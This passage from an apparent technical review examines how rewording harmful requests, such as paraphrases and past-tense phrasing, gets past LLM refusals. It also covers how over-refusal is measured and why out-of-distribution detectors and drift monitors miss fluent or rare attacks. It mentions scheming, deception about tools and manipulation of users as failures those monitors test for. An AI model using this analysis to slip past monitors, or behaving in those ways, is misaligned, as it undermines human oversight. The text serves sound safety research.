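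A smaller study, *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, shows the same pattern with more rewordings. GPT-4o complied at least partly with only 4.4% of the reworded requests. But for 18 of the 65 original requests (27.7%), all of which it had refused at first, it complied at least partly with one or more of the 25 rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 4.4% chance of success, that share would have been about 67%. Some of the rewordings asked for less detail than the original, so they were not all the same request.

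The average is a reasonable guide to traffic from ordinary users, who reword requests without looking for a weakness. For an attacker, who can try several forms and keep the one that works, the union is the better guide.

### Could the new failures be chance?

Models can vary their replies even at temperature 0, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware, so testing five forms gives five chances for an unsafe reply to appear at random. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues sent the original version of each request five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's wording differed in 98% of the repeats, but on both models 0 of 370 requests went from safe to unsafe (95% confidence interval up to 1.0%). Changing the form had produced new failures on 9.2% and 6.2% of the requests to these two models, so random variation explains very few of them.

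Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found far more noise after sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times each. The verdict changed for 5% to 12% of the requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

Several differences probably account for the disagreement. Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance), so a shift from refusal to a hedged answer counted as a change. Larsen's test set also included copyright requests, which were by far the least stable kind and fall outside Zhou and colleagues' four categories of harm. Larsen's judge was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the judge gave the replies mixed labels.

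The zero is therefore believable for the two models that Zhou and colleagues retested, but it may not hold for the others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures. At the higher temperatures that many products use, noise alone would cause some failures.

### The same rewordings on harmless prompts

A model that changes its answer when a harmful request changes form may be unstable in general. To test this, Zhou and colleagues put 250 harmless prompts from XSTest through the same five forms. They counted a prompt as a new over-refusal if a model answered it in the original form but refused it in at least one other. The rate was 6% on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% on DeepSeek-V3. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, rewording caused new over-refusals at well over twice the rate of new unsafe replies.

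So rewording seems to cause more unsafe replies in some cases and more needless refusals in others. As with personas, a large input distance would not show which to expect.

The comparison is loose because the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics. Zhou and colleagues also do not report repeating the test on the harmless prompts, so some of the new over-refusals could be noise. A better control would pair each harmful request with a harmless one in almost the same words. Neuwinger and colleagues built such pairs by filling the same template with harmful or harmless specifics, but human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. When they disagreed, it was often because the softened version still read as harmful.

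### ParaGuard and the 0.60 cutoff

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studies over-refusal on a larger scale. It looks for cases where a model accepts one wording of a harmless request but refuses a close paraphrase. Its test set, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts, built from 2,000 that look risky but are supposed to be harmless, with five paraphrases of each. Each paraphrase had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to its original, measured with MiniLM, a small encoder. It also had to differ enough in spelling and get a middling score from automatic risk classifiers.

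A keyword check then sorted the replies into acceptances and refusals. Such checks are unreliable, and one that Zhou and colleagues tried missed most of the softer refusals. By this check, Llama 2 13B refused 62% of the prompts, while Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7%.

To measure contradictions, Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. Each pair got a confusion score:

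$$\text{score}=0.4\,D+0.1\,P+0.5\,Q$$

$D$ is the average distance between the two prompts' token embeddings, $P$ is the difference in the probabilities the model gives to their tokens, and $Q$ is the difference in perplexity, scaled between 0 and 1. A refusal counted as severely confused if its average score was at least 0.75. 40.9% of Mistral 7B's refusals were severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen 3 8B's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one is much less consistent.

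That may well be true, but the score appears to be backwards. A contradiction is most serious when the two prompts are nearly the same, but all three terms grow as the prompts become more different. If a model refused a prompt and accepted an exact copy of it, the score for that pair would be about zero. The gap between Mistral's and Qwen's scores therefore does not show which model contradicts itself more.

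The similarity cutoff causes a second problem. A cosine similarity of 0.60 is an angle of about 53 degrees, which lets the meaning change a lot. A question about making candles and one about storing them could easily pass. The guard that Frias audited failed with the same cutoff. Anonto and colleagues describe one group of 436 prompts as similar on the surface with some drift in meaning. The five accepted neighbours can also come from anywhere in the collection, so they need not be paraphrases of the refused prompt.

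A model that accepts one ParaGuard prompt and refuses its neighbour may therefore be responding to a real difference between them. The share of paraphrase groups in which the model accepted some versions and refused others would be a simpler and more convincing statistic, provided a person had first checked that the versions meant the same thing. Anonto and colleagues do not report this figure.

### A thousand rewordings of each request

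An older experiment made refusal look much weaker. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, took the 100 JailbreakBench requests and gathered about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each, plus about 1,000 natural-sounding questions on closely related matters. GPT-4o gave no unsafe replies to the originals at temperature 0. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the reworded versions did much better:

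| Rewordings tried on GPT-4o | Requests with at least 1 success in 1,000 | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average successes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrases | 67% | 38% | 6% | 22 |
| Related natural questions | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36 |

The average success rates are 2.2% and 3.6%, similar to the low single-form rates that Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The higher figures of 67% and 89% come from adding up the failures over 1,000 attempts.

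With that many attempts, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in every 1,000 at random, about 63% of the requests would seem to get an unsafe reply at least once. This judge flagged 10.5% of the safe replies in a human-labelled set. Its error rate on plain refusals must be far lower, because when Addepalli and colleagues sent each original request 100 times at temperature 0.5, only 3% of the requests ever got a reply judged unsafe. But the related questions probably drew more replies containing general information, which are harder to judge. The judge also compared each reply with the reworded question, so a reply could count as unsafe without helping with the original request.

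Addepalli and colleagues measured distance, which few of these studies do. For GPT-3.5, they counted a related question only if its embedding was similar enough to that of the original request. As they raised the required similarity, fewer requests had a related question that drew an unsafe reply, though the share was still close to 80% at a similarity of 0.7. The drop could mean that unsafe replies become rarer near the original request, but a stricter requirement also leaves fewer questions to try, which alone would lower the share. The paper does not give the success rate per question at each level of similarity, which would show whether unsafe replies do become rarer.

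### Why the past tense worked so much better

Both the past-tense experiment and Zhou and colleagues' test included GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording succeeded on 57% of requests at the first attempt, whereas the most effective of the five forms reached 7.0%, so the number of attempts can't explain the gap.

Temperature probably explains little of it either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran the models at temperature 1, which makes unlikely replies more common. But sending each original request to GPT-4o 100 times at temperature 0.5 got past refusal for only 3% of them. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o under the same name, so Zhou and colleagues may have tested a safer one.

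The judges also differed, and the wording of a judge's instructions can change the measured rate of harmful replies. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of the same judging instructions, and DeepSeek V3's measured rate on HarmBench ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that variation came from copyright requests. In every other category the rate varied by 5.4 points or less, so the wording of the instructions is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap on requests about fraud or hacking.

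That leaves the choice of rewording, which is probably the main reason. Zhou and colleagues picked general-purpose changes in advance, and none of them made a request sound like history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported on one change because it worked so well. Their rewordings also often turned an order into a question, which earlier seemed like it might explain much of the effect on GPT-4o. But the indirect form is also a question, and it raised GPT-4o's unsafe compliance only from 5.4% to 6.2%. Question form alone therefore seems too weak to explain the effect, although the two studies used different requests and judges. Adding the past tense as a sixth form, with the same 370 requests and the same judge, would be a much better test.

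## Detectors that score how unusual one text is

Developers can't test a model on every possible form of a request, so some want a detector that compares each text with familiar ones and flags it if it is too unusual. This approach fits the theory of mismatched generalization, under which a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request that looks unlike its safety training. Such a detector doesn't need examples of new attacks, but it works only if harmful texts look more unusual than harmless ones.

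Two widely used scores are perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, which can use either a text's embedding or a model's internal activity.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token $x_i$ in a text a probability that depends on the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

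Suppose a language model assigns the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty per token was therefore the same as if there had been four equally likely tokens at each step.

Because perplexity averages over the whole text, a short anomaly can go undetected in a long text. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Replacing five of them with tokens that have a probability of 1/4,096 raises it only to about 5.7. A text in which every token has a probability of 1/8 has a higher perplexity, 8, although none of its tokens is very unlikely.

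One remedy is to score the text in short stretches, a method called windowed perplexity. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond AUROC* against twelve kinds of attack, using four older open models. They set the threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users. On three of the models, the detector caught every example of an attack that adds a computer-optimized string of characters to a request. Averaged over all twelve kinds of attack, it caught only 12% to 25% of examples, and its ROC-AUC was 0.52 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. It did worse on attacks written in fluent language. Requests reworded in the past tense are also fluent, so perplexity would probably miss most of them.

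### Mahalanobis distance

Let $\mu$ be the average embedding of the reference set, and let $\Sigma$ be its covariance matrix, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of an embedding $z$ is

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose the average is at $(0,0)$ and the two coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. The point $(4,0)$ has a distance of $4/4=1$, and the point $(0,3)$ has a distance of $3/1=3$. The second point counts as more unusual even though it is closer to the average in a straight line.

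Accounting for how the safe texts' embeddings are spread can improve detection. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Straight-line distance from the safe average separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread, reached 0.944.

The same adjustment makes the score very sensitive in any direction where the reference texts hardly vary. If the reference texts are all in English, a text in another language will probably get a large distance whatever its topic.

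### The MOOD benchmark

To test a detector on unfamiliar failures, researchers need to know what it was trained on. Commercial safety classifiers are trained on huge datasets that probably include most known failures, so Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* presents their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), released in May 2026. It allows a detector to use only a pretrained model and a restricted training set. The set contains about 534,000 general instruction-following examples and 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe.

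The researchers left seven kinds of failure out of the training set and used them as tests:

- jailbreaks
- lies about missing or broken tools
- secret use of tools
- insecure code
- scheming, where the model's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful aim
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user

Jailbreaks are the only kind that directly concerns refusal. For scheming, flattery and control, the users' messages come from the same source as in training and only the model's reply is unusual, so an input-distance measure could not detect those three kinds. The MOOD detectors use the reply as well as the request, so a monitor that uses only the request would probably catch fewer jailbreaks than they do.

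Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B as a safety classifier, then added a score for unusualness:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{classifier}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{unusual}}(x)$$

The researchers chose the largest weight $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They then set the threshold so that the combined score flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of 2,160. This procedure does not penalize false alarms on unfamiliar safe conversations. To measure those, they machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili.

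| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Average over the seven unseen failures | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier alone | 46.3% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The averages here are lower than the paper's, which rise from 38.8% to 45.7%, because the paper also includes the familiar unsafe conversations, and every detector in the table caught about 91% of those. Detection of unseen failures does improve, but unevenly. None of these detectors caught more than 9% of either kind of deception about tools, or more than 2% of the insecure code.

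Perplexity looks like the better trade-off. Mahalanobis distance caught another 3.6% of the jailbreaks but flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation, so a company with Swahili-speaking customers couldn't use it as it stands. Swahili is an extreme test, though, and a milder harmless change might cause far fewer false alarms.

### The case for such detectors

Feng and colleagues argue that developers will never foresee every failure, so a monitor should also check whether a conversation resembles any it has processed before. False alarms have drawbacks, but they may be worth accepting to catch a catastrophic failure.

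They also tested the alternative of training the classifier on more kinds of failure. For each kind of failure, they trained six classifiers, each with one of the other kinds added to its training data, and counted the cases that at least one of them caught. They then trained a single classifier with all six kinds added, to see whether variety itself helps. The single classifier caught more scheming than the six together (81.6% against 58.4%) but fewer jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%), so more varied training helps with some new failures and not others.

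Detectors of unusual text also need little compute. A classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with both scores, caught an average of 29.9% across the seven unseen failures. A classifier with 32 billion parameters caught 28.5% without the scores. This is a good reason to add the scores, although both classifiers missed more than two thirds of the failures on average.

Ganguly and colleagues trained their detector, T3, without harmful examples. It embeds each text with three encoders, measures the text's position relative to the nearest texts in embedding space, and learns what those measurements normally look like for safe text. They tested it on harmful requests that attackers disguise as innocent study questions. T3 reached an AUC of 0.98 and could catch 95% of these requests while flagging 4.4% of safe prompts. If that result holds in use, a request that looks ordinary to a person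 may still have an unusual embedding.

These results call for caution. In the benchmark tests, the safe prompts come from general instruction collections and the harmful ones from other datasets, so a detector can score well by telling the collections apart. T3's AUC on OffensEval is 0.99, for example, but OffensEval consists of social media posts, and a detector that only distinguished posts from instructions would also do well. For the study questions, the most useful control would be harmless questions in the same style, such as a student asking how candle wax burns.

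The other problem is that two of T3's four measurements depend on the other texts in the test batch, so the same prompt could get a different score in a different batch. After the researchers removed those two measurements, T3 wrongly flagged between 21% and 35% of safe prompts on four benchmarks when set to catch 95% of harmful texts, up from under 2%. A monitor that sees one request at a time may perform more like the reduced version.

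T3 also performs poorly when safe and harmful texts are alike. Its AUC was 0.58 to 0.68 on XSTest and 0.61 to 0.73 on BeaverTails, a collection with human safety labels. Ganguly and colleagues also tested it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which sometimes differ by a single word. Neither T3 nor any other method they tried did better than chance on these pairs. They accept this limit and suggest passing borderline cases to a model that can reason about intent.

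### How strange were the jailbreaks?

The T3 paper argues that attacks must depart from natural language to work. The past-tense experiment is a counterexample, since plain historical questions got past refusal on most models. It therefore matters a good deal whether MOOD's jailbreaks are more unusual than those questions.

The jailbreaks that Feng and colleagues tested are probably more unusual than a change of tense. To check that these jailbreaks were absent from the training data, the researchers described them as prompts in which the user encodes the message, surrounds a harmful question with irrelevant material, or explicitly asks for a reply in a make-believe setting. An AI judge found that 98% of the jailbreaks fitted this description. A short question about how people used to do something has none of these features, so the rise from 46.3% to 64.7% is weak evidence that Mahalanobis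 distance would catch a change of tense.

How well a distance detects jailbreaks also depends on which model and tokens it is computed from. Feng and colleagues got their best result from the internal activity of their own safety classifier at the last token of the conversation. When they used activity from the original pretrained model instead, the combined detector caught 50% to 53% of jailbreaks, at most 7 points more than the classifier alone. Averaging the safety classifier's activity over all tokens gave 51.9%, so the larger gain needed both the safety training and the last token. An ordinary text encoder has no safety training, so its distances may be closer in usefulness to those of the pretrained model.

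The gain also depends on the threshold. By the paper's average, adding Mahalanobis distance raised detection from 44.1% to 56.3% when the detector could flag 2% of familiar safe conversations, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% when it could flag 0.5%. Operators of a busy service would probably want the stricter setting. These figures come from an appendix table that doesn't quite match the main results at 1%, so the exact gains are uncertain.

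### Adding harmless examples to the reference set

Feng and colleagues cut the false alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% by adding 20 harmless Swahili samples to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis score. Average detection of the failures stayed at 44.8% on the paper's measure. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the texts are harmless.

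The formula shows how 20 samples among tens of thousands can make so much difference. Suppose the reference set has 50,000 conversations that do not vary in one direction, and that Swahili moves a conversation a distance $s$ in that direction. Twenty Swahili samples are a fraction $f=0.0004$ of the set, and they add a variance of about $fs^2$. The standard deviation becomes about $0.02s$, so the shift counts as $s/(0.02s)=50$ standard deviations, where before it had no upper limit. Feng and colleagues say that typical distances in their data are 50 to 100, so an extra 50 in one direction no longer stands out much.

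The calculation also suggests that adding harmless Swahili examples may reduce the distance for harmful Swahili conversations by the same amount as for harmless ones, because the covariance matrix doesn't record why a text moved in that direction. MOOD does not test this, and its unchanged detection rate doesn't rule it out, because the failures it tests are not Swahili conversations. The safety classifier might still catch harmful Swahili conversations, but the distance would then add little protection in that language. The risk matters most for models that refuse less reliably in translation, as Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct did.

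The same reasoning applies to tense. Ordinary traffic includes many harmless history questions, so a realistic reference set would already vary in tense.

Tehabsim and colleagues provide related evidence that changing a reference set can improve detection of one attack while weakening detection of others. They studied MTK, a detector that compares a model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts that resembled one attack. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other kinds of attack fell from 78.9% to 72.7%, compared with a control that swapped in ordinary harmful prompts. On Mistral, the change did not improve detection of the intended attack, and detection of the other kinds fell from 41.7% to 9.5%. The study changed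 the harmful references rather than the harmless ones, so it doesn't confirm the inference about Swahili. Still, it means that a developer who edits a reference set should repeat the detection tests on every kind of attack.

### False alarms on changed layouts and real traffic

Harmless texts can look unusual for more ordinary reasons than being in Swahili, such as their layout. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a developer's instructions to a model. It changed the layout of harmless prompts by wrapping them in JSON (a data format), surrounding them with other text, or adding an opening that resembled a system prompt.

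| Detector | Harmless security-themed prompts flagged | Such prompts flagged after a layout change |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 18.0% | 22.2% |

Shire and Kim trained the first three detectors themselves and used the other four as released. The prompts were difficult because they discussed subjects such as system prompts and attacks. The three detectors they trained raised false alarms on only 1% to 5% of more ordinary harmless prompts. Changing the layout seems to have roughly doubled the false alarms for most of the detectors, though the comparison is approximate because the layout changes were tested on 333 prompts drawn from the larger set in the middle column.

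All seven are trained classifiers, not distance measures. They may have learned to associate JSON or certain phrases with attacks, whereas a distance measure would flag a layout because it was rare in the reference set. The results therefore don't give a false alarm rate for Mahalanobis distance, but they are a good reason to test it on harmless layout changes.

Shire and Kim also tried adding harmless examples, using 419 security-themed prompts for retraining. DeBERTa-v3's false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-themed prompts from public collections. The 20 Swahili samples may have a similarly narrow effect. They removed most false alarms on other Swahili text, but nobody has shown that they help with another unfamiliar language or an unfamiliar layout.

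Even ordinary English prompts can be flagged more often than a threshold was set to allow. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a tidy public collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. Windowed perplexity flagged 12% to 17% of these, depending on the model, and MTK flagged 12% to 27%. Each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so chance could plausibly produce rates up to about 9%, but most of the measured rates are well above that. MOOD's 1% threshold likewise holds only for conversations like those in its training set.

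Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but revealed attacks that the detectors were missing. On Llama-2, MTK ranked one kind of attack above harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of those attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4%. It caught all of them at 7.6%, because most of their scores were just below the first threshold. A high AUC like T3's therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch many attacks at a false alarm rate a company can accept.

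### Why safe examples don't show which way is unsafe

Similarity to the average safe example is a simpler score than Mahalanobis distance. Kadadekar proved in October 2026 that safe examples alone cannot determine whether safe or unsafe texts will score higher.

Give every embedding $z$ a length of 1, and let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the average safe and unsafe embeddings. These averages are usually shorter than 1, because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel out. The score is the extent of $z$ along the safe average, $z^{\top}\mu_s/\|\mu_s\|$. Subtracting the mean score of unsafe texts from the mean score of safe texts gives

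$$\Delta=\frac{\|\mu_s\|^2-\mu_u^{\top}\mu_s}{\|\mu_s\|}$$

A useful score needs $\Delta$ to be positive, but nothing in the safe examples guarantees that. Suppose the safe average has a length of 0.5 and the unsafe average lies on the same axis:

| Length of the safe average | Length of the unsafe average | Gap between mean scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $(0.25-0.10)/0.5=+0.3$ |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | $(0.25-0.40)/0.5=-0.3$ |

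If 60% of the unsafe embeddings point along the axis and 40% point the opposite way, their average has a length of $0.6-0.4=0.2$. If the split is 90% and 10%, the length is 0.8. In the second case, unsafe texts look more like the safe average than safe texts do. A developer who has only safe examples has the same data in both cases, so they cannot tell which one applies.

Unsafe examples remove the ambiguity because they allow the score to be the dot product of a text's vector with $\mu_s-\mu_u$. The gap between the two groups' mean scores is then $\|\mu_s-\mu_u\|^2$, which is 0.09 in both cases and can never be negative. The order of the means is therefore fixed, but the two groups may still overlap heavily.

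The proof helps explain the weak results of Kadadekar's audit. On two human-labelled collections, similarity to the safe average had an AUC of 0.457 to 0.545, compared with 0.588 to 0.738 with an unsafe reference. Each prompt had both safe and unsafe responses, so the encoder couldn't succeed just by recognizing a dangerous topic. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of these collections, response length alone reached 0.595, better than similarity to the safe average with any of the four encoders. On a third collection, labelled by AI models, that similarity did worse than guessing (0.358 to 0.405), as in the example with a negative gap.

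Inputs may be easier to judge than the responses the audit studied in one respect, because a harmful request often has a recognizable topic. Kadadekar found that prompts alone could predict the safety label of the response fairly well (AUC 0.68 to 0.83) when the collection mixed many topics and the score used both safe and unsafe references. Topic helps much less in predicting which rewording of the same harmful request will get past refusal.

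The proof also covers only similarity to a single average, and Kadadekar says that it does not extend to Mahalanobis distance or other models of how safe text is distributed. A weaker version of the argument plausibly does. The safe examples determine any new text's score, but they contain no information about where harmful texts will fall. Mahalanobis distance detects only the harmful texts that lie outside the safe region, as many of MOOD's jailbreaks did.

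Labelling harmful examples is unpleasant work, so it would be convenient to use unlabelled traffic as the second reference. If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is unsafe and the average of all the traffic is $\mu_m$, then

$$\mu_s-\mu_m=\pi(\mu_s-\mu_u)$$

The difference points in the right direction, but when 5% of the traffic is unsafe, it is only a twentieth of the full gap. In Kadadekar's data, the safe averages of the two samples already differed by 0.64 to 1.40 times that gap, because the samples contained different mixtures of text. With 5% unsafe responses in the unlabelled sample, the AUC fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. A reference made from 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses gave an AUC of 0.571 to 0.791. Most services probably receive far less than 5% harmful traffic, so a few hundred labelled harmful examples would be more useful to them than a very large log of past requests.

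## Drift statistics over batches of traffic

Batch statistics, which compare a batch of inputs with the reference set, can detect slight changes if they affect enough of the inputs. Refusal failures are hard to detect this way because harmful requests are usually a tiny part of a chatbot's traffic.

### Jensen-Shannon distance

One common batch statistic compares how often words, or short fragments of words, occur in the two batches. Let $p$ and $q$ list the frequencies of each fragment in the two batches. The entropy $H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ measures how hard it is to predict a fragment drawn at random from a batch. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, define it, is

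$$D(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two batches is the unpredictability that mixing them adds. It is 0 when their fragment frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no fragments in common. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence.

Suppose 90% of the words in one batch are "candle" and 10% are "wax", and in the next batch "wick" replaces "wax". Each batch has an entropy of 0.469 and the mixture has 0.569, so the divergence is 0.1 and the distance, which is its square root, is about 0.32. The divergence equals the share of the text that changed, and Gerlach and colleagues show that this holds whenever completely new symbols replace old ones. A distance of 0.30 therefore corresponds to replacing $0.30^2$, or 9%, of the text with fragments that never occurred before.

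As with averages, two samples from the same source have a positive distance by chance alone. By the same paper's approximation, chance adds about $V/(4N\ln 2)$ to the divergence when each batch has $N$ fragments of $V$ different kinds. With 10,000 kinds and a million fragments per batch, that gives a distance of about 0.06. For whole words, the error shrinks more slowly as the batches grow, because larger batches contain new rare words.

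### DriftGuard

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used this distance to monitor classifiers that label comments as toxic or harmless. A classifier missing a toxic comment is roughly like a chat model failing to refuse, but the experiment did not test refusal.

In one test, the classifier learned from older comments on news sites and then labelled 6,500 comments from 2017. In the other, it learned from a different collection of comments and then labelled 3,000 examples from DynaHate, which people wrote to be difficult for hate-speech classifiers. These are five of the seven monitors:

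| Monitor | Alarm threshold | Later news comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Rise in share of attacks on identity groups | 0.005 | 0.0325 (alarm) | No data |
| Rise in the classifier's uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.0065 | 0.2188 (alarm) |
| Rise in average toxicity score | 0.03 | -0.0007 | 0.1409 (alarm) |
| Rise in missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | 0.005 | 0.0123 (alarm) | 0.1311 (alarm) |

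The distance raised no alarm in either test, although missed toxic comments rose by 1.23 percentage points in the first and 13.11 in the second. The second failure is more serious because the classifier's accuracy on DynaHate was only 55.7%. The reported figures imply that about 55% of the examples were toxic, so labeling every example toxic would have been almost as accurate.

However, whether the alarm fires depends on a threshold that Xin and colleagues chose. They describe their thresholds as operating points for the experiment, not universal constants. A threshold of 0.25 would have caught DynaHate, and one of 0.05 would have caught both changes. The distance was also larger where the harm was larger, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. It is harder to find a threshold that catches harmful changes without constant false alarms, and the study doesn't help with that because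 it includes no batch with only benign drift. It also gives no distance between two random samples from the same source, so some of the 0.0775 distance may be sampling error.

The rise in misses on the news comments may not mean that the classifier got worse, either. The monitor counts misses as a share of all comments, and that share also rises when more of the comments are toxic. About half of the later batch was toxic, and the classifier caught 84.5% of those toxic comments. Xin and colleagues do not report the share it caught in the earlier batch. If half of that batch was toxic too, the share caught fell slightly, from 87%. If the classifier had caught 85%, the rate they tuned it to reach, then only about 43% of the earlier batch was toxic, and most of the extra misses came from the increase in toxic comments. On DynaHate, the classifier caught only 71% of the toxic examples, so it almost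 certainly got worse on that data.

Every monitor that raised an alarm on the news comments used human labels, which a live system doesn't have in time. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but their experiment used the true labels. On DynaHate, monitors of the classifier's own scores also raised alarms, so watching a model's outputs can help when the change is large. Even then, an average toxicity score would also rise if people wrote more toxic comments and the classifier were working perfectly.

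### A dilution example

The distance between two batches' average embeddings can also miss a serious change in refusal, as an invented example shows.

Assume that every embedding has length 1, so that the straight-line distance between two of them is

$$\|u-v\|=\sqrt{2\,(1-\cos(u,v))}$$

Assume also that 0.1% of requests are harmful, and that everyone who sends them starts to reword them. Each new version has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the old one, which is close to the Czech average for a change of tense, so the distance between the two is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.447. If all the harmful requests move in the same direction, the batch average moves by $0.001\times0.447$, or about 0.00045. If they move in different directions, it moves by less.

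Finally, assume the rewording raises unsafe compliance from 1% to 57%, as putting requests in the past tense did on GPT-4o at the first attempt. For comparison, suppose that in another week, a harmless 5% of the traffic switches to another language, and each request in the new language has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its original version.

| | Harmful requests reworded | Harmless requests in a new language |
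|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 0.1% | 5% |
| Distance each request moves | 0.447 | 1 |
| Largest possible move of the batch average | 0.00045 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe answers per million requests, before | 10 | 10 |
| Unsafe answers per million requests, after | 570 | 10 |

The harmless change can move the average about 110 times as far as the harmful one, so no threshold on this distance could flag the harmful change without also flagging the harmless one.

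The harmful change is also smaller than sampling error. If $\mu$ is the true average embedding, two batches of $n$ independent requests from the same source typically have averages about $\sqrt{2(1-\|\mu\|^2)/n}$ apart. For 100,000 requests per batch, that gap is 0.0045 if $\mu$ is near zero and 0.0032 if it has length 0.7. The rewording shifts the average by at most 0.00045, usually in a direction unrelated to the random gap, so a typical gap would grow only from 0.00447 to 0.00449. The language change would stand out because it is more than ten times the sampling error.

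Larger batches reduce the sampling error, but each batch would need about ten million requests to bring the error down to the size of the harmful shift. A large service could collect that many, but larger batches don't shrink the harmless changes, which would then set off the alarm even more reliably.

Jensen-Shannon distance has the same problem in a milder form. If harmful requests make up 0.1% of the text, rewording them can raise the divergence from zero to at most 0.001, which is a distance of 0.032. Replacing 5% of the text with a language in a new script gives a distance of up to 0.22. Neither change would trigger an alarm at DriftGuard's threshold of 0.30.

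### How much ordinary traffic drifts

The 5% language change is a made-up example, but large harmless changes in traffic are common. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared batches of 1,000 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They used MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is near 1 for similar batches and near 0 for very different ones. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average. Batches from different periods scored 0.54, batches from different groups of users 0.61, and batches from different places 0.05. Language differences may partly explain the 0.05, since an example prompt from Paris is in French although the study was meant to include only English.

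They also fine-tuned small models on one batch and compared their answers with those of models fine-tuned on data like the new batch. The models trained on the wrong period lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Those trained on the wrong group of users lost 87% and won 2%, even though the measured drift between user groups was slightly smaller. The results differ partly because both models in the time comparison learned from the earlier months. The study measured general answer quality, not refusal, but here too the size of the drift poorly predicted how much worse the answers became.

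### More sensitive tests

Comparing the average embeddings of two batches can miss changes in spread or shape. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes a kernel test, maximum mean discrepancy, that can also detect these changes because it maps each embedding into a much larger space before comparing the averages.

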